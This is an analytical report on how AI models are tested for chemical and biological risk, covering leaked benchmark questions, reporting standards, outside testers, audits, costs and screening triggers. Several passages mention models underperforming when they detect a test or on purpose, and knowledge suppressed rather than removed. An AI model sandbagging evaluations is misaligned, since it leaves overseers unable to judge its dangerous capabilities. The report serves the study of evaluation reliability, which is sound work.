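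Leaks can also affect tests graded by running code. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, hidden checks decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden check required. A music textbook could have suggested plausible ranges, so the model may have guessed them. Earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence, because they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model kept following the old one.

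### How much a leak adds to a score

Finding a leak does not show how much it mattered, because the model might have known the answer anyway. To address this, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 invented four-option programming tasks. Each answer depended on a made-up fact, so nobody could work it out without being given that fact. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then test every task on one version that had seen its answer and one that had not.

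The versions not trained on the answers scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Training on the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference to this advantage, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Paraphrasing a leaked benchmark therefore does little to fix it. The exact figures should not be applied to WMDP, because Singh repeated the facts many times in training and a real model can answer many questions without a leak.

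Even so, a leak of this size could mislead a developer comparing its model with others. For example, Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, which supported Meta's case for release because three rivals had scored higher. If leaks had added ten points to each rival's score, the rivals' true scores would have been 73.2% to 76.4%, and Code World Model would have been the strongest of the four. There is no evidence that this happened, and Code World Model was well behind its best rival on SecureBio's private virology questions, which supports Meta's conclusion.

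### What withheld and refreshed questions repair

Detecting leaks from outside is difficult. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across different kinds of leak and stages of training. One common precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of text that test makers put in their files. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file. But the string does not help when someone copies a question to a blog without including the string.

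A more direct check is to compare a model's scores on the published questions with its scores on similar withheld ones. If it does much better on the published set, that set has probably leaked. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for each of its evaluations and regularly makes this comparison. When it runs its other private tasks for developers, it does not share the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that nobody can train a model on the tasks it failed.

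The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP could now serve the same purpose. But the difference in scores between the withheld and public questions has a margin of error of about nine points, which is larger than three of Singh's four main effects, so the comparison would reveal only a large leak.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding some test questions but says experts still disagree about how many. A developer can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks only withholding a large share would substantially reduce this risk. But withholding more questions leaves less for outsiders to check.

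Adding new questions avoids this problem for a while. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding programming problems, so testers can use ones that appeared after a model's training ended. Outsiders can still inspect them, but scores from different years are harder to compare because the newer questions may be easier or harder. Neither remedy fixes a question that was badly written or guessable from the start.

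### When a score falls further than the ability

Developers have more reason to want a low score on a dual-use test than a high one. They can lower the score honestly, by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but if they target the removal at the benchmark, the score may fall further than the model's dangerous ability.

WMDP comes with a collection of biology papers that researchers can use for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to compile a list of words for filtering training data, then measured the result with WMDP's questions. This is a sensible way to study filtering, but the filter and the test have a common source, so the filter may let through dangerous knowledge that the test also fails to detect.

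The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. It lowered the WMDP score about as much as filtering did. But after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained much of their biology score, while the filtered models did not. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that the models still had. The filtered models did know less, though they could still use facts that someone gave them.

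A tester can guard against this by using questions unrelated to the material that guided the removal, and by retesting the model with reference documents and after further training. Models may also underperform when they detect a test, which would make any low score less reassuring.

### Epoch AI's survey of eight companies

In a June 2025 survey, Ho and Berg classed about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's as benchmarks. Outsiders could check a smaller share than that, because the count included private sets of questions. Ho and Berg found that most of the remaining tests were described in so little detail that readers could do little more than trust the company.

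Their main example is Anthropic's trial testing whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk, and that people with only the internet scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had published neither the scoring guide nor the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell what the threshold meant.

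Ho and Berg accept that a scoring guide for weapons plans could help an attacker. But they argue that information hazards are unlikely to explain all the secrecy, because companies also left out harmless details, such as the highest possible score, who did the red-teaming, and whether the elicitation was thorough. The argument is convincing for the first two, though a full account of elicitation might sometimes help an attacker. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. They would put more trust in outside testers.

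Outside reporting has improved since then. SecureBio now publishes its own reports on some unreleased models, alongside its public dashboard of scores. According to its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to the model for eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning it. SecureBio also acknowledges that the model's refusals in two of the experts' own fields made it hard to establish the full extent of the model's knowledge. Readers can use these details to judge how much to trust the result.

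Some developers' reports are more detailed too. Meta gave the number of WMDP questions, the margins of error and the share of questions that a rival model refused. But Vaccaro and colleagues complained in 2026 that many red-team exercises produce only summaries too terse for anyone to repeat the work.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned such complaints into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories, but a single test normally has to meet at most 23 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.

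| Category | What the report should explain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which ability and attacker the test concerns, what score would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are, what kind they are, and how the testers wrote, checked and graded them |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
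| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why another comparison is better |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results, and who disagreed |

Each criterion earns no credit, half credit or full credit. A developer can black out the sensitive parts of a sample question. It can also omit a hazardous detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about it.

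STREAM grades the developer's report of a test rather than the test itself. A complete report of a poor test could therefore earn full marks, but it would also let readers see that the test was poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, applied it to reports from the spring of 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), found that none met the standard in full. For the test that each report documented best, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Seven criteria went entirely unmet in all three reports. For example, none included a sample question or an account of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

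Small omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which it asked the models to pick a single correct answer. The equal scores suggested no progress, but when SecureBio required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, because SecureBio published it later. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini outscored them on three of six tests and was possibly level on the others, though on one test the experts had faced a harder format.

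The most serious gap may be that developers don't say what result would change their conclusion. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that developers often report strong scores and conclude that the model is safe, without explaining why the scores support that conclusion. If developers had to say beforehand what result would worry them, readers could at least check whether the model had produced it.

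The comparison fairly describes three reports, but it is old, and the companies wrote all three reports before STREAM existed. Gupta and colleagues repeated in 2026 that no report had met the standard, but they were citing earlier work and had not graded newer reports.

STREAM's first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, as does the guidance for automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. The most detailed reporting standards therefore cover the tests that were already the easiest to check.

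### What each remedy lets an outsider verify

| Remedy | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the method but not the content | Whether the design could support the conclusion | That the testers followed the method and the secret questions were good |
| An outside tester publishes its own report | That a second group reached the stated result | That the tester had enough time and access, and that its private tests were good |
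| An auditor reviews the full evidence in confidence | That someone outside the company has checked the public summary against the evidence | The auditor's skill and independence |

Developers should at least publish their method, because most of it is harmless. ISED suggests that testers describe how they built and checked a secret set of questions, perhaps with invented examples. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* calls for one sample question with the hazardous parts removed, and for the expertise of any people who took part. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues kept the attack plans private but published the design, so readers can see that the study had no group that revised its plans without the model. Readers still can't check whether the experts graded the plans well.

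An outside tester can check the result if the developer cooperates. SecureBio chooses its own methods, states who funded the work and says which versions of the model it received. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. These rules prevent a developer from secretly changing the findings, but the developer can still give the tester too little time.

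A confidential audit could reach evidence that the other two remedies don't cover, such as tests that a company ran and never reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to internal records, training processes and staff. The company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. Of the four proposed levels of assurance, the first matches the best current practice, and the fourth would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also worry about auditors who depend on the companies that pay them, and want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

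Cryptography could reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, mentions cryptographic commitments, in which the developer would publish a digital fingerprint of a file containing the questions, scoring guide and threshold before a test. An auditor who later received the file could confirm that nobody had changed it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a more ambitious idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which could show that a particular private model achieved a stated score without revealing the model's weights or training data. Such a proof would expose an invented score, but not poor elicitation or leaked questions. It would also help little with red-team exercises, because their result is an expert's opinion.

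An auditor with access to the developer's training data could search it for a benchmark's questions, which is easier than inferring a leak from the model's answers. Exact searches would still miss paraphrases and translations, so the auditor would also want to test the model on withheld questions.

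## What the methods cost and how they are combined

Withheld questions, outside testers and audits make results easier to trust but testing more expensive. A developer that releases many models cannot easily afford an expert exercise or a laboratory trial for each one. Most proposals therefore use benchmarks to decide which models need fuller testing. This saves money only if benchmarks are as cheap as people assume, and it is safe only if a low score justifies skipping the other tests.

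### Building a benchmark and running it

METR estimates that Active Site's laboratory trial, which had 153 participants, cost $1.9 million. A set of questions can cost less or more than that to build: METR's estimates are $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

Running a benchmark is much cheaper, because the tester pays mainly for computing. If each answer cost 50 cents, asking each of the 322 virology questions ten times would cost $1,610. Trials become cheaper to extend once they are under way. METR says most of the costs are fixed and giving participants another model is straightforward. But testing a model released a year later requires new participants, because the original ones have already learned the tasks.

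The gap is clearest in the cost per model. If a benchmark cost $0.4 million to build and testers ran it on 40 models, construction would add $10,000 to the cost of testing each one. Active Site's $1.9 million paid for a single result, which covered a mixture of models.

However, METR notes that models beat most benchmarks within months. Replacing them brings their yearly cost closer to that of trials. If developers had to replace LAB-Bench every six months at the same price, they would spend $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for two trials. Replacing the Virology Capabilities Test that often would cost $0.8 million a year.

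METR's argument applies to benchmarks meant mainly to show that models do worse than experts. The Virology Capabilities Test stopped being useful for that in early 2025, but SecureBio was still using it to compare OpenAI's models in November 2026. Its cost per year of use is therefore much lower for a developer who wants to compare models than for one who wants to rule out a capability.

The trial was inconclusive, so its $1.9 million price also understates what a conclusive answer would cost. A trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success would need about 880 people. At Active Site's average of roughly $12,400 a person, it would cost $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because many costs are fixed, but spending on materials and laboratory space would still grow.

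The cost of expert exercises varies even more. SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours, which would cost about $6,600 at a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour. Amazon's study, with more than 500 participants and two panels of experts, must have cost far more.

### Time and people

METR considers a shortage of talent a bigger obstacle to trials than money, especially a shortage of people who can run complicated operations. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for over a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Researchers also have to search hundreds of pages of conversations for the places where a model gave wrong advice. METR's essay predicts that later trials will go faster, though its author helped run this one and wants Active Site to run more.

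Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. SecureBio's 18-day assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra fitted into that time, but an eight-week trial would not. Four new frontier models launched while Active Site's trial was running. Developers can therefore seldom use a trial to decide whether to release a particular model, unless they are willing to wait for months.

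Rushing can weaken cheaper tests too, and testing more often is not worthwhile if each test reveals less of what the model can do. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The extra days had allowed staff to improve their elicitation, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

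### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore wants tests that can keep up. Its policy combines two kinds:

- **Scalable evaluations** are automated tests of proxies for dangerous abilities. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.
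- **Deep dives** provide further evidence and check whether the automated tests measure the right things. They include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

Every model the policy covers takes the automated tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action.

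Following a high score with a deep dive is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it can correct only false alarms. A dangerous model that scores low may never reach the experts. OpenAI promises periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but it doesn't say how often they will happen or commit to including low-scoring models. Having experts test a few low-scoring models would be the most direct way to find out what the automated tests miss.

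Deep dives can be quick. OpenAI used a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments to make its first decision about Astra, though a comparable check in biology might take weeks of laboratory work.

### METR's template and its trial schedule

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It excuses a model from fuller testing if three conditions hold:

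- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below experts and leading models on inexpensive tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The general benchmarks are useful because WMDP scores closely follow general ability. The other two conditions cover models that might not fit that pattern, such as a mediocre general model that is unusually strong in biology.

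METR leaves the exact cutoffs blank and gives reference scores instead. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its cutoff at 45%, so that a model that reached it could still improve somewhat before matching GPT-4o.

Once a model fails any of the conditions, the developer must look for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this one reliably cannot. The developer has to try hard to make the model succeed, including by retraining it and giving it better tools. The developer repeats this process for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power), and at least every six months.

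The template suggests using the leading models of early 2024 as the reference point. Because that reference point is fixed, the exemption will cover fewer and fewer models. Reflection AI's Beam, which outscored human experts on SecureBio's tests, would almost certainly not qualify for it.

METR proposes running benchmarks on every frontier model and a large trial about twice a year. The trials would show whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do with a model's help. If a trial revealed more uplift than the scores had suggested, developers could lower their triggers and strengthen the safeguards on models already in use.

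METR limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a model comes out just after one trial begins, the next trial might not start for six months and would take another two months to run. Active Site took almost six months to publish its results. At that pace, the public could use a dangerous model for over a year before the trial evidence appeared, although the researchers could warn the developer sooner.

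METR also mentions a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the wait, but each model would have fewer users. If Active Site had divided its 77 participants with AI access equally among four models, each group would have had about 19 people. At the control group's success rate, only one or two people in each group would have completed the core tasks. A continuous trial might reveal a trend over several years, but it could not support a conclusion about any single model.

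### What triggers fuller testing

Company policies and the EU's code now combine light and full assessments in similar ways, but they differ in what triggers a full one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases the trigger partly on time passed, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases it mainly on changes in the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers severe risks, uses both criteria.

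| Policy | Light testing | What starts a fuller assessment | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests before release, and lighter checks when a model or its risks may have changed | A need for more evidence, or signs that the earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |
| Google DeepMind | General benchmarks after further training, sometimes with automated tests of dangerous capabilities | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later gain that could undermine the earlier case | Depends on the pace of progress |
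| Anthropic | No fixed list of tests | The public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | A report on all public models every three to six months |
| European Commission | Automated tests at points the developer chooses, such as a stage of training | A model's arrival on the market, or later changes or incidents that undermine the earlier case | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
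| METR's template | Inexpensive benchmarks | Failure of any of the three conditions, then a fourfold rise in effective compute | Six months |

A trigger based only on training would miss some important changes, such as a developer giving an existing model new tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. The EU's code therefore lets developers define their trigger points by the amount of training, the computing power at the time of use, who has access and what the model can connect to. METR's six-month rule has a similar purpose, because people keep finding ways to get more from a model after its training ends.

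Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Not specifying them in detail keeps the company from relying on a test that has saturated, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has followed its own rule. Readers could disagree about how large a gain counts as "significantly more capable." Publishing a provisional trigger score for each release would give outsiders something to check, even if later evidence could override the score.

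The EU's code requires a full assessment to include open-ended testing, so a benchmark alone is not enough. The code allows some exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no other reason to expect more risk.

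Saturation is especially dangerous when a developer checks only whether a new model scores higher than an old one, because two models with nearly perfect scores look equally safe even when the new one is far more capable. With a fixed cutoff, a saturated benchmark results in every strong model going to the experts, which is expensive but safe. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement errors, which should keep developers from missing such a gain in capability if regulators enforce both requirements strictly.

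### A two-stage test of twenty versions

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a benchmark can save as a first screen. Suppose a developer produces 20 model versions in a year, 4 of which exceed a capability threshold. The screen costs $2,000 per version, and an expert exercise costs $300,000. The screen flags 95% of the versions above the threshold and clears 75% of the rest.

On average, the screening flags 3.8 of the 4 dangerous versions (4 × 0.95) and 4 of the 16 others (16 × 0.25), or 7.8 in total. The expert exercises on these cost $2.34 million and the screening costs $40,000, so the developer spends $2.38 million, compared with $6 million for sending all 20 versions to the experts. Assuming the experts catch every dangerous version they see, screening first means missing an average of 0.2 dangerous versions a year, or one every five years.

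If saturation made the screen flag all 20 versions, the developer would spend $6.04 million, slightly more than without a screen, but the failure would at least be obvious from the amount spent.

Poor elicitation does the opposite. If the screen caught only 70% of the dangerous versions, it would flag 6.8 versions and miss 1.2. The developer would spend $2.08 million, so testing would appear $300,000 cheaper. A model that deliberately underperformed could have the same effect. If a model does this, OpenAI's policy is to find elicitation methods that overcome the underperformance, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored.

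The developer could check for misses by sending the experts two randomly chosen cleared versions each year, at a cost of $600,000. But if the experts found nothing dangerous in ten years, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of cleared versions were dangerous. Companies could learn more by pooling their results and choosing versions that scored just below the trigger, where misses are most likely.

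Screening can also make testing more accurate when experts are scarce. Suppose a team of fixed size has to test all 20 versions and is so rushed that it catches only 80% of the dangerous ones, or 3.2 of the 4. With the screen, the team can spend about two and a half times as long on each flagged version. If it catches 95% of the dangerous versions that reach it, it finds 3.6 of the 4, even allowing for those the screen misses.

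### Setting the trigger

The developer can make the screen more cautious by lowering the score that triggers an expert exercise. The table below uses the same invented prices. Its last column shows each option's extra cost over the one above it, per additional miss prevented.

| Trigger | Dangerous versions caught | Other versions cleared | Versions sent to experts | Total cost | Versions missed | Extra cost per miss avoided |
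|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 90% | 4.8 | $1.48 million | 0.8 | – |
| Medium | 95% | 75% | 7.8 | $2.38 million | 0.2 | $1.5 million |
| Low | 99% | 50% | 12.0 | $3.63 million | 0.04 | $7.8 million |
| No screen | – | – | 20 | $6.00 million | 0 | $59 million |

The right choice depends on how much harm a missed version could do. If a missed version had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage before anyone corrected the mistake, catching it would be worth $10 million. That would justify the low trigger but not an expert exercise for every version. Nobody knows the real probability, but a developer that estimated it would at least have to explain why it considers a trigger low enough.

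To turn this into a score, the developer can estimate the score of a model exactly at the capability threshold, then subtract a safety margin. If the estimate is 60%, the developer might subtract 3 points for measurement error, 8 for better elicitation that someone might discover later, and 5 for improvements before the next full assessment. The trigger would then be 44%. METR's template asks developers to publish both the score they would expect from a dangerous model and a lower score below which they are confident that a model is not dangerous.

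Google's alert thresholds are similarly meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but a closer look shows that it is still far from that level, Google may change the threshold. Changing it is reasonable when the closer look provides good new evidence, but a company could also do so to avoid inconvenient results. The company should therefore publish its reasons and set the new threshold before it tests the next model.

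### When to retire a benchmark

Running cost is rarely a good reason to retire a benchmark. At the prices in the example, a $2,000 screen pays for itself if it correctly spares just one model version in 150 from an expert exercise. Developers should stop screening leading models with a benchmark when it flags all of them, because the results then don't help experts decide where to look. The benchmark can still be useful for weaker models and for research on removing dangerous knowledge.

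A replacement benchmark can be worth its price even if it saturates quickly. The medium trigger saves an average of $181,000 for each version tested. An equally effective new benchmark would recover its construction cost after three versions if it cost as much as the Virology Capabilities Test, and after about 16 if it cost as much as LAB-Bench. A single developer might not test that many versions before the benchmark saturated, but several developers sharing it probably would. They should first run the old and new benchmarks together on a few models so they can compare later scores with earlier ones.

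A developer can also stop screening for a threshold that it assumes its models have crossed. OpenAI already treats its leading models as High in biology, so another high score on a test for that level would not change their safeguards. Its experts' time is better spent testing for the Critical level.

### Stricter rules for downloadable weights

All these savings depend partly on being able to correct a mistake, which a developer can no longer do once people have downloaded the weights.

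Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a trial would expose a missed version on the company's servers within six months, but that people would keep using the same version for five years if they could download it. At a constant rate of risk, serious harm would be about ten times as likely, and preventing the miss would be worth $100 million instead of $10 million. That is more than the $59 million in the last row of the table, so the developer should send every version to the experts. The difference would be smaller if people soon abandoned old models for better ones.

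The tests also need to be harder when the weights will be released, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. OpenAI says its evaluations should include retraining when it plans to release the weights. It also counts such a release as a change that can require a new assessment, even if the model is already available through OpenAI's own products. By contrast, one route to approval in Google's framework is a judgement that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Weighing the two is reasonable, but a developer can't do it well without knowing what a retrained version could do.

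The strongest objection to a stricter rule is that it achieves little when people can already download an equally capable model, as Meta and Reflection AI argued. This is a good reason to relax the rule for a model that is clearly weaker than existing ones, but not for one that only matches them on a saturated benchmark. The developer of a leading model could first offer access through its own servers, and publish the weights only after experts have tested a retrained version and a trial has reported its results. The EU's code lists such staged access as an example of a safety measure. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, possibly for more than a year if the trial took as long as Active Site's.
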